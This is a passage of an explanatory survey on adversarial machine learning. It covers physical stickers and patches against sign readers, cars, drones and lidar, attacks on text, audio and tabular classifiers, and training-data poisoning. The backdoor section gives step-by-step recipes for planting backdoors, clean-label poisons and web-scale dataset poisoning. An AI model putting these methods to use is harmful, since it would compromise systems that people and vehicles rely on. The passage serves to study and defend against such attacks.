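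Athalye and colleagues tested the method on Inception v3, whose weights they had. They altered 1,000 photographs, each with a randomly chosen target label, and the network gave that label in an average of 96.4% of simulated views. The figure for virtual solid objects was 83.4%. They then 3D-printed a turtle with the target "rifle" and a baseball with the target "espresso", and took 100 photographs of each from many angles. The network labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16 and a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, something else wrong in 31 and a baseball in 10. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Two objects are too few to give a general success rate, but the results refuted the idea that a change of viewpoint is enough protection.

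### A patch for any scene

The turtle still looked like a turtle. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be subtle and instead let the attacker replace a small part of the picture completely. They chose the patch p that maximises

E over x, t, l of [ log P(target | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where A applies the transformation t to the patch and pastes it into the image x at the location l. The average now covers different images as well as different views. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know what else will be in front of the camera, as with the universal perturbations of the previous section. The limit is on the patch's area, and inside that area the pixels can take any value.

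In a demonstration by Brown and colleagues, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed sticker, or patch, on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. Training photographs may show several things but carry only one label, so Brown and colleagues suspect that the network learns to pick out the most conspicuous item, and that the patch is more conspicuous to it than any real object. A picture of an actual toaster, pasted in at the same sizes, worked much less well. A patch disguised with a tie-dye pattern and a peace sign kept much of its effect.

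The researchers made the sticker for VGG16 and four other networks, all of which they could inspect. When they tried it on Demitasse, an image-recognition app from another developer, it had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

### The stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues used a similar average, but took many of the views from real photographs of signs, because simulations can miss physical effects. They also confined the changes to certain areas of the sign. To choose these areas, they first let the attack alter the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels, and looked at where the changes gathered. Another penalty discouraged colours that a printer can't reproduce. The resulting black and white stickers resembled graffiti.

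The researchers had built the classifier themselves to recognise 17 kinds of American sign, which it did with 91% accuracy. It gave a stickered stop sign the target label, "Speed Limit 45", from all 15 combinations of distance and angle that they tried, between 5 and 40 feet away. They then filmed the sign with a phone on a car driving towards it at up to 20 miles per hour, and the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. Against a second classifier, for which they computed new stickers, it succeeded in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the sampled frames.

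These figures depended on Eykholt and colleagues cropping every picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they cropped more loosely and at random, the two classifiers gave the target label in 70% and 60% of cases, although they still gave some wrong label in 90% and 100%. A car has no one to crop its pictures, so it needs a detector, a network that finds and labels the objects in a picture. According to *Adversarial camera stickers*, Lu and colleagues showed that the leading detectors of the time still recognised the stickered signs. Eykholt and colleagues responded with a version of the attack that misled a detector.

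### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier, a car's speed-sign reader, in real driving conditions. Tests of this kind usually covered one car model, so they didn't show how common the weakness is. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They don't reveal which four because of an agreement with the manufacturers.

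Wang and colleagues chose attacks that hide a sign from the car and that had already transferred between models in physical tests. These were the detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, a 2019 attack by Zhao and colleagues, and a 2022 attack by Jia and colleagues. None of the teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. They computed each attack on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and put the printed stickers on a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. They then drove past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons, three times for each combination. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

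Every car displayed the unaltered signs every time. The table gives the results for the altered signs and for a separate test of whether the car remembers a sign.

| Car and sign | Combinations that hid the sign | Car remembered the sign for a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
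| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.7%) worked, but those two worked on all three runs. The original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%. The rates reported for individual attacks were also a poor guide to which would succeed. Jia and colleagues' attack had the highest rate, 89.8%, but failed on every car. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers had the lowest, 18.9%, but hid Car 2's stop sign when computed on Faster R-CNN.

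Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous, because it counts every car sold by five candidate brands, while they tested only one model from each of four. Three runs in good light are also weak evidence about how the attack would work in rain or at dusk. The study does show that an attacker with no access to a car's software can sometimes hide a stop sign from it reliably, but can't count on the same stickers working on another car.

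### How a car's memory changes the result

To test for memory, Wang and colleagues showed a parked car a sign for one or three seconds, took the sign away for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars behaved as though the sign was still there until they had passed its position, whereas ordinary object tracking usually keeps a detection for three seconds at most.

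An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed the whole way, because one clear view puts the sign into memory. Someone who wants the car to see a false sign needs to succeed only once. Suppose the approach contains m periods, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and an attack succeeds in each period with probability x. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ
chance of showing a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

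With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the chances are about 3% and 97%. An average over frames, which earlier papers usually used, would give 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues used a version of these formulas that allows a different success rate at each distance, and applied it to attacks on detectors whose weights the attacker knows. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers hid the stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10% of those taken between 5 and 10 metres away. The estimated chance of hiding it throughout the approach was 6.6%. Zhao and colleagues' attack hid the sign in 87.1% of frames, but the estimated chance of hiding it throughout the approach was 45.1%. Their method for showing a false stop sign had a higher success rate of 87.6%, which fell to 64.2% when it was transferred to other detectors. Wang and colleagues didn't try false signs on the four cars, so the 64.2% is not a success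 rate against products.

The formulas multiply the success rates as if the periods were independent. A pattern that works at one moment probably tends to work at the next, which would make hiding a sign easier than estimated. Memory also doesn't fully explain the failures on real cars. All six combinations failed against Car 1, which had no such memory, while both successes were against a car that did have it. The stickers may have transferred badly to the cars' detectors, whose design is secret.

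### Tests from 2025 and 2026

An error in a detector does not always change what the vehicle does. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss more than 70% of objects but had no effect on the complete driving system, which includes tracking, planning and control. It also cites patches on the road surface that made an automated lane-centring system steer out of its lane before a driver could react. Testing only the detector therefore doesn't show whether an attack is dangerous.

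In a test described in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers fixed a patch printed on A4 paper to a pedestrian's chest and filmed him with an iPhone from a car moving at about 7 km/h. The detector found him with over 90% confidence when he wore a blank sheet and missed him completely when he wore the patch. The test was limited because it did not involve the car's own systems.

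The best recent evidence of an attack on finished products comes from *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), which targeted camera drones that follow a person. The drone draws a box around the person in each frame and flies forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. The researchers printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes the tracking network draw the box too small. The drone responds as if the person were moving away and flies closer, until the attacker can catch it with a net gun or it crashes into the umbrella. On a drone the researchers had built, using tracking networks they could inspect, the attack always pulled the drone close enough. They also captured or crashed commercial drones without access to the software, in tests that covered the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI NEO and the HoverAir X1. Unlike a car, which needs only one clear view to remember a sign, these drones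 act on every new box, so each box that is too small brings them a little closer.

Attackers might also use a self-driving car's continuous adjustments to steer it over a whole journey. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), an attacking car drives in front of a self-driving one and displays patches that change along the way, while both cars obey the traffic rules. The self-driving car reached the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 simulated routes. The attacking car has to stay ahead for the whole trip.

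Many self-driving cars also carry lidar, which measures distances by timing the reflections of its laser pulses. An attacker can send false pulses, which add points to the lidar's picture of the scene or erase real ones. *ATLAS* (2026), a set of simulated tests, assumes an attacker at the roadside who knows the lidar's published scanning pattern but nothing about the software that interprets the points. According to *SLAMSpoof* (2025), early attacks added a few hundred points, while the best can now corrupt 99% of the points across an angle of 83 degrees.

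Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, extended this to moving vehicles, using equipment that finds the car's lidar and keeps a laser aimed at it. They report attacks on a car travelling at 60 km/h. The tests that erased an obstacle used a small experimental vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, at 5 km/h on a private road at night. The results show that aiming at a moving car is feasible, but they come from a research vehicle, not a commercial robotaxi.

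### Traffic cones on robotaxis

People have stopped robotaxis in service by much simpler means. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco calling themselves Safe Street Rebel began placing traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars run by Waymo and Cruise. A car with a cone on its bonnet stopped and did not move until somebody removed the cone. The activists opposed the expansion of robotaxi services, which California's regulator was then considering.

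They needed no gradient, printer or knowledge of the software. In NIST's terms this was an availability attack, since the aim was to take the cars out of use. It is also hard to prevent by making the classifier more accurate, because stopping is a reasonable response to an unexplained object on the bonnet, and a car that had learned to ignore cones there might also ignore something that mattered.

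### Checking over time and across sensors

A car that remembers the signs it has detected is harder to fool by hiding a sign but easier to fool with a false one. A system can instead check whether successive frames are consistent, for example by rejecting an object that appears suddenly or a bounding box that changes size implausibly. An attacker who knows about such a check can design an attack that passes it. Xie and colleagues made their umbrella pattern shrink the box consistently across space and time, and report that it gets past the most advanced checks of this kind.

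A second sensor helps if the attack doesn't affect it and the system gives it enough weight. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, traces the steps from a false laser pulse to a collision. An attack that erases an obstacle from the lidar's reading leads to a collision only if that reading outweighs the other sensors when the car combines them, and if the attacker keeps up the deception at close range. A car that gives enough weight to its cameras can therefore stop such an attack from causing a collision.

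Distance sensors are less useful for reading a sign, because a sticker hardly changes the sign's shape. A map could supply the missing sign, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that 12 of the 13 car brands they identified as offering sign recognition check the camera against a map. The websites and manuals of those 12 mention only the camera.

### Masking the patch

A defence can also try to remove the patch from the picture. The difficulty is that it doesn't know where the patch is. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, cover different parts of the image in turn, using masks large enough that at least one of them hides the whole patch. They then use an ordinary classifier as follows:

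1. Classify the image once under each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each label that disagrees with the majority. Leave its mask in place, add every mask in turn as a second one, and classify again.
3. If a minority label stays the same under every second mask, return it. If none does, return the majority label.

Suppose a patch makes a classifier label a dog as a cat. Most masks miss the patch, so the majority label is "cat". When one mask covers the whole patch, the classifier outputs "dog", and the label stays the same whichever second mask is added, because no patch remains. The defence therefore returns "dog". If another mask covers only half the patch and the classifier outputs "fox", adding a second mask that covers the whole patch changes the label to "dog", so the defence discards "fox".

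For some images, this reasoning proves that no patch of the permitted size can change the final answer. The proof applies when the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. The correct label then always passes the second round, and a wrong minority label always fails it. If the correct label is already in the majority, the last step returns it. Researchers can check the condition on labelled test images without running any attack.

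Xiang and colleagues' defence provably labels 62.1% of ImageNet test images correctly, whatever an attacker puts in a square patch covering 2% of the pixels and wherever the patch is placed. It labels 83.9% of unattacked images correctly. Earlier defences with such proofs reached about 55% at best on unattacked images, because they relied on specially restricted networks. The newer defence works with any classifier but must run it many times per image.

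The guarantee depends on the size of the patch, because the masks have to be at least as large as the patch. A square patch that covers 2% of a square image has sides about one seventh as long as the image's. Xiang and colleagues also analyse rectangular patches and pairs of patches, but the defender has to set the limits in advance. If a poster covers an entire stop sign, a mask over the poster leaves none of the sign for the classifier to read. PatchCleanser labels whole images, so the proof doesn't directly apply to a detector that has to find the sign first.

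## Text, sound, files and records

A sticker has to work when seen through a camera, but it can carry almost any printed pattern. Other inputs are more constrained. An email has to make sense to its reader, a program has to run, and a loan application has to describe somebody who could exist. An attacker who ignores these limits may find a list of numbers that misleads the classifier but matches no real email, program or applicant.

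### From numbers back to objects

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the "problem space" of real objects from the "feature space" of the lists of numbers that a classifier works on. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its numbers, x = φ(z). In a simple email filter, φ might count how often each of 10,000 words occurs in an email.

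The gradient attacks described earlier find a change δ to the numbers. With a digital image, the attacker only has to save the new pixel values as a picture. With the email filter, he has to write an email with the new word counts. Many emails can share the same counts, because counting ignores word order, and some counts, such as fifty uses of "the" and no other words, match no email that anyone would read. In cases like this, the mapping from objects to numbers usually has no inverse. It often has no gradient either, so the attacker can't calculate how a small edit to the object will change the numbers.

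Pierazzi and colleagues list four limits that an attack on real objects has to respect:

- **Available changes.** The attacker may be able to add material to a file but not remove any.
- **Preserved meaning.** The altered object must still do what the attacker needs. For software, researchers check this by running tests, since no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically.
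- **Plausibility.** The object must look normal to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive any cleaning that happens before classification, such as compressing an image or filtering noise out of a recording.

Meeting these limits usually alters other features too. If the attacker adds a sentence to an email to raise the count of one word, the counts of the other words in the sentence also rise. Pierazzi and colleagues call these changes side-effect features and write them as η, so the classifier receives x + δ + η instead of x + δ. The side effects may help or hurt the attack. They compare this with the projection step in PGD, which pulls an image back inside the budget. A PGD attacker can calculate the projection in advance, but here the attacker generally has to build the object to find out what η is.

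They also prove that a misleading object can exist only if a misleading list of numbers exists within the limits on the features, and that the reverse holds if the attacker can set every feature freely. That is roughly true of pixels but rarely of software. A test that changes only the numbers can therefore show that a classifier is safe from a class of attacks, but if the classifier fails the test, that doesn't prove that anyone could build a misleading object.

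Pierazzi and colleagues showed that the gap can be bridged for malicious software. Working with about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, they produced altered malicious apps that evaded a leading research detector and a version of it that other researchers had hardened against attack. Altering each app took a few minutes on average. They assumed an attacker who knows everything about the detector. The detector examined apps without running them, so the result doesn't extend to systems that monitor what a program does.

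### Swapping words in a review

Text has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter. The smallest edit replaces, adds or removes a character or a word, and even one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms and needs the classifier's scores but not its weights.

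TextFooler first finds out which words matter by deleting each one in turn. Suppose a classifier gives "a dull and predictable film" a score of 0.95 for "negative". Without "predictable" the score is 0.90, and without "dull" it is 0.60. The importance of a word is the drop that its deletion causes, so "dull" gets 0.35 and "predictable" gets 0.05. (If deleting a word changes the label, the rise in the new label's score counts as well.)

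The attack then takes the most important word and looks up as many as 50 words with similar meanings, using a table that represents each word as a list of numbers. It keeps those with the same part of speech and discards any that would change the text's meaning too much, as measured by a separate language model. If any of the remaining words change the label, the attack chooses the one that best preserves the meaning and stops. Otherwise it substitutes the word that lowers the score most, perhaps "slow" for "dull", and moves on to the next most important word.

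Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on 1,000 texts from each of several collections. The table gives three of their results for BERT, the strongest classifier they attacked.

| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
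| News items, by topic (AG) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |

The attack changed about 13 of 215 words in the long reviews but more than a fifth of the words in the news items, so it is less certain that the news items kept their meaning. Jin and colleagues report a similarity score of 0.86 for the altered long reviews and 0.57 for the news items, where 1 would mean no difference. But the score comes from the same language model that the attack used to choose its replacements, so it isn't an independent check.

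Jin and colleagues also report that human readers still classified the altered texts correctly and found the grammar acceptable. Two judges assessed 100 sentences in each of two tasks. Only one task used film reviews, and these were short ones altered to mislead a different network. The judges therefore did not directly check the long reviews behind the most impressive figure, the fall from 90.9% to 13.6%.

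### Making a recogniser hear another sentence

Sound recordings are more like images than text is. A recording is a long list of numbers, often 16,000 for each second, and an attacker can change every one of them slightly. Speech recognition is harder to attack because a recogniser writes out a whole sentence instead of choosing a label, and an attacker who wants a particular sentence has to get every word right. The best earlier method, Houdini, could only produce phrases that sounded similar to the original.

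Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, removed that restriction in an attack on DeepSpeech, a neural network that turns speech into text. They adapted their attack on image classifiers to look for a small change to a recording that would make the network output a sentence of their choice. They could also hide a sentence in music, or make the network transcribe nothing when somebody spoke.

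People could easily hear the changes in these early recordings, and the attack failed when a loudspeaker played the recording to a microphone. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes both weaknesses and addresses the first with auditory masking, the effect by which a loud sound stops people from noticing a quieter one. Qin and colleagues put the changes where the original recording would cover them. Listeners in their study effectively couldn't detect the changes, and the recogniser produced the chosen full sentence every time.

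They made less progress on the second problem. Their recordings survived realistic simulations of the distortion that a room adds, but simulation is weaker evidence than a test in a real room. This distortion matters for attacks on voice assistants, which listen through a microphone, but not for attacks on services that transcribe uploaded files, which receive the attacker's audio data directly.

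Some attackers may only want the transcription to fail. A later paper by other researchers with the same main title, *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2021), describes making a "vocal mask" from a recording and laying it over the original. The masked audio fooled five speech recognisers, including DeepSpeech, although people could still make out the words.

### The cheapest change to a loan application

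Banks and insurers often classify people from a table of facts about them. The columns are in different units, and some are much easier to change than others, so an L∞ or L2 budget, which treats all the numbers alike, makes little sense. It is more useful to measure how difficult or expensive each change would be for the attacker.

Suppose a lender adds up points for three features and approves any application with at least 25 points.

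| Feature | Points | This applicant | What she can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional contact details given | 1 each | 2 | Up to 5, at no cost |
| Savings | 3 per £1,000 | £2,000 | She can borrow money to show more, at £20 per £1,000 |
| Length of credit history | 2 per year | 4 years | Nothing |

She has 2 + 6 + 8 = 16 points and needs 9 more. An attack that ignored the last column and minimised the L2 change would move each feature in proportion to its points per unit. It would add 0.64 of a contact detail, about £1,930 of savings and 1.3 years of credit history. Nobody can make these changes, because contact details come in whole numbers and past credit history can't be altered.

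The cheapest possible change begins with adding three more contact details, which is free and brings her to 19 points. The other 6 points have to come from savings, so she borrows £2,000 at a cost of £40. Using savings alone would have cost £60. In the table's units, her change has an L2 norm of 3.61, about 50% larger than the impossible change's 2.41, so a small norm does not show that an applicant can make a change.

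Side effects can raise the cost. If the lender also takes off 1.5 points for a large recent deposit, the borrowed money leaves her score at 23.5, so she has to show another £500 and the total cost rises to £50.

Her application is an adversarial example only because she will give the money back, so she is no more likely to repay the loan. If she had really saved another £2,000, the higher score might be correct. Researchers working with tabular data therefore have to ask whether a change to the input also changes the right answer. This question hardly arises when someone alters a few pixels in a photo of a panda.

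A thief with a stolen card faces similar limits. He can choose what to buy and how much to spend, but he can't change the owner's past purchases, and a fraud detector may compare his purchases with those. In other tables, the columns depend on each other. A record of network traffic might list the number of packets, the total number of bytes and the average packet size, and changing only one of these would describe a connection that can't exist. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that detect network intrusions, gives such dependencies as one reason why gradient attacks are impractical there. It also says that outsiders can't see a deployed detector's gradients and that the system isn't built to answer their queries. The paper may be biased towards this conclusion, because it argues against expensive defences.

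### What real attackers do

If laboratory attacks predicted practice well, there should be traces of them in real incidents. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), from universities and companies including Meta and Norton, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or from the use of gradients.

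Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company's detector of phishing pages, which are fake web pages that imitate a trusted brand to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, and experts had to sort them by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. When the researchers examined a small part of the remainder, they found simple tricks that have been known for decades.

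However, these pages are a biased sample, because they are the ones the detector scored between "phishing" and "harmless". If a skilled attacker had optimised a page until the detector scored it as clearly harmless, the experts would not have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that some attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

Attackers may have good reasons not to craft inputs to fool a classifier. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, which combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, such as those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system's response is also delayed, so a spammer may not learn which action caused it. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues similarly note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence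 Security* that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is part of a larger system.

Attacks also take up the attacker's time, which researchers rarely measure. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker short of time might well prefer the third-placed team's method. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

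### Phishing pages that got through

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024), Ji, Lee and colleagues tested detectors from the research literature on 451,514 real phishing pages they had collected between 2021 and 2023. Many of these detectors find the logo on a page, compare it with a list of known logos, and raise an alarm if the logo matches a brand that doesn't own the web address.

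Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 missed pages by hand, 1,000 for each of six detectors. For the four detectors that rely on logos, between 35% and 76% of the misses involved a visible difference, such as a missing logo, a new colour or added text. Not all of these were attempts at evasion. Up to 19% of a detector's misses involved an outdated logo, which a phisher may have copied from an old page.

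In the other misses, the logo looked much like the real one. Ji and colleagues suggest that some phishers may be making subtle changes to stay just below the detectors' thresholds, and point to a Facebook logo altered in areas that could affect a detector. This is weak evidence of deliberate tuning, because every missed page scores below the threshold by definition, and resizing or poor image quality could also lower a score slightly.

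The researchers also compared simple changes with gradient-based ones. They took the login or main pages of 110 brands, altered the logos and paired the pages with misspelt web addresses. The detector Phishpedia caught 67.7% of the pages with unaltered logos, 58.3% when the logos were altered with PGD, a gradient-based method, and only 11.4% when the logos were removed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PGD, because the researchers used one set of altered logos against every detector, and changes computed for Phishpedia itself might have worked better. Even so, an attacker choosing between these two methods would do far better by removing the logos, which needs no mathematics.

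Routine maintenance affected Phishpedia more than PGD did. Adding about 100 newer logos to its list of some 3,000 raised the share of real phishing pages it caught, among those imitating brands on the list, from 74.5% to 88.0%.

A phishing page also has to fool a person, and removing the logo may make that harder. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023), Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues showed 126 people real phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector, without telling them the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled most participants, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised other pages as fake. Counting the pages a detector misses therefore overstates the number of successful attacks.

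A system's weakest part may lie outside its classifier. In *I can't recognize (yet)*, Yuan, Rado and colleagues reduced the detection rate of two leading research detectors to zero in laboratory tests by interfering with how the detectors capture a page before classifying it. Training the classifiers to resist PGD would not have prevented this.

The field evidence comes mostly from phishing and spam, where attackers send huge numbers of low-effort attempts and lose little when a filter stops one. An attacker with a single valuable target has more reason to work for weeks on one input, and would leave far fewer traces for researchers to count.

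## Tampering with training data

The attacks described so far change the input to a trained classifier, but some attackers can't change that input. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. She can't edit those emails, but she can send her own emails to people whose mail the filter learns from. This is a poisoning attack, and it works because training fits the weights to whatever examples it receives, including the attacker's.

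A poisoner may have one of three aims. The crudest is to lower overall accuracy, for instance by mislabelling genuine examples. Shafahi and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which changing 3% of the training set cut test accuracy by 11%, even with strong defences. An owner who tests the classifier before using it is likely to notice such a drop. The second aim is to have one chosen input misclassified, such as the competitor's email, while the classifier handles everything else normally. The third is to plant a backdoor, whose trigger the attacker can later add to any number of inputs.

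### A backdoor step by step

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays another company to train a network. The customer tests the result on images that the company has never seen and rejects it if the accuracy is too low. A dishonest company can plant a backdoor in a digit classifier as follows:

1. Choose a trigger. Gu and colleagues used one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every ordinary image of the collection.
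2. Copy a random share of the training images and add the bright pixel to each copy.
3. Give the copies wrong labels. In one version of the attack, a 1 with the trigger gets the label "2", a 2 gets "3", and so on.
4. Train the network on the originals and the copies together.

The backdoored network misread 0.48% of ordinary test digits, compared with 0.50% for an honestly trained one. When the trigger was present, it gave the attacker's label more than 99% of the time. The attack succeeded even when backdoored images made up only 10% of the training set. In some runs, Gu and colleagues also had to adjust the training settings, which an outsider who only supplies data can't do.

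A linear classifier shows how tampering with training data can leave accuracy on ordinary pictures unchanged. Suppose a positive weighted sum of the pixels means "cat", a negative sum means "dog", and one pixel is 0 in every ordinary picture. That pixel adds nothing to the sum, so fitting ordinary pictures puts no constraint on its weight. Now the attacker adds cat pictures in which the pixel is 1 and the label is "dog". Training can fit them by lowering the pixel's weight, say to −8. Any cat picture that scores less than +8 with the pixel at 0 is then classified as a dog when the pixel is 1, while the scores of ordinary pictures stay the same.

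Gu and colleagues also attacked a network that finds American traffic signs in photographs. They added triggers, which were pictures about the size of a Post-it note, to stop signs and labelled those signs as speed-limit signs.

| Trigger used in training | Average accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs | Stop signs with trigger read as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
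| None | 90.0% | 88.3% | Not tested |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues judge the average accuracy good enough to pass a customer's test. A customer who checked each type of sign separately might have been suspicious, because accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by as much as 12 percentage points. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, though this was a single photograph.

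A backdoor can also survive some retraining. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored network on clean pictures of Swedish signs, it labelled 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The attacker could reduce accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1% by taking the weights leading into the neurons that responded to the trigger and multiplying them by 20 before handing the network over. This also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs to 68.3%.

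Later studies often assume a weaker attacker. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), the attacker can alter part of a public training set but has no access to the network or its training. The attacker computes a separate trigger for each image, so no single pattern recurs across the poisoned images.

### Poisons with correct labels

Somebody who looks through the training data may notice a stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by using only images whose labels look right. Suppose the attacker wants a network to label a particular photograph of a fish, the target t, as a dog. He takes a photograph of a dog, the base b, and searches for a poison image p that minimises

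‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

Here f gives the network's features, which its last layer uses to compute the scores, and both distances are L2 distances. The first term pulls the poison's features towards those of the fish, the second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog, and β sets the balance between them. The software alternates between a gradient step that reduces the first term and a step that moves the pixels partway back towards those of the dog. The result still looks like a dog, so an honest person labels it "dog".

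Shafahi and colleagues call this a feature collision. Suppose the network has two features, and the fish is at (8, 2) while most dogs are near (1, 9). The poison looks like a dog but is at (7.9, 2.1). To label it correctly, training has to move the boundary to put it on the dog side. The fish is only 0.14 away from the poison, so it usually ends up on the dog side too, even though the photograph of the fish is unaltered.

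In their first experiment, Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an already trained network on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, plus one poison image. They ran the attack 1,099 times, with a different target each time, and it always succeeded. Accuracy on other photographs fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the network that computed the features. The last layer also had 2,048 adjustable weights for 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poison.

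A single poison image failed when every layer of a small network was retrained on CIFAR-10, because the network learned new features that separated the poison from the target. An attack with 50 poisons, made from different base images and each blended with a faint copy of the target, got a bird labelled "dog" in about 60% of attempts. When the targets were aeroplanes, the success rate was 53% for those chosen at random and 70% for those the network classified with the least confidence.

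Other researchers relaxed the remaining conditions. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) describes poisons that work on networks the attacker can't inspect, and *MetaPoison* (2020) reports success against networks trained from scratch. Targets differ widely in how easy they are to attack. Xu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) that averaging results over random targets hides this variation, and that researchers should test attacks on the hardest targets. They also recommend that defenders identify the most vulnerable inputs and protect those first.

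### How an outsider gets data in

Most poisoning studies assume that the attacker can add or change training examples. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined how an attacker might do this. The publishers of many large image collections distribute only a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Some of the domain names expire, and anyone can then buy one and put a different picture at the old address. Everyone who downloads the collection afterwards will receive the new picture.

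An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year at 2023 prices. New datasets are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000.

To test whether this would be enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the collection, and trained a network to match pictures with captions. They couldn't change the captions, so they chose pictures whose captions already suited the attack. The network gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of attempts. In a second test, the attack caused a filter for explicit images to flag a chosen picture more than 90% of the time.

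They also looked for signs that somebody had already done this. In one older collection they found a single domain that had changed hands and now served different pictures, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found no such domain in LAION-400M.

Tampering with Wikipedia requires a different method, because volunteers soon remove most malicious edits. But many training sets use periodic copies of the site, and an attacker can predict roughly when the copying program will reach each article. Carlini and colleagues estimate that well-timed edits could have altered 6.5% of the English articles in a copy. This estimate ignores limits on how fast one person can edit.

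Automatic labelling can also poison training data. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) considers malicious files that attackers have altered to fool one detector. A second detector then labels these files for use as training data. If it labels a file as malicious, training on that file may make the next detector more robust. If the file fools the second detector too, it enters the training set labelled "harmless" and poisons the data.

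### Checking where the data came from

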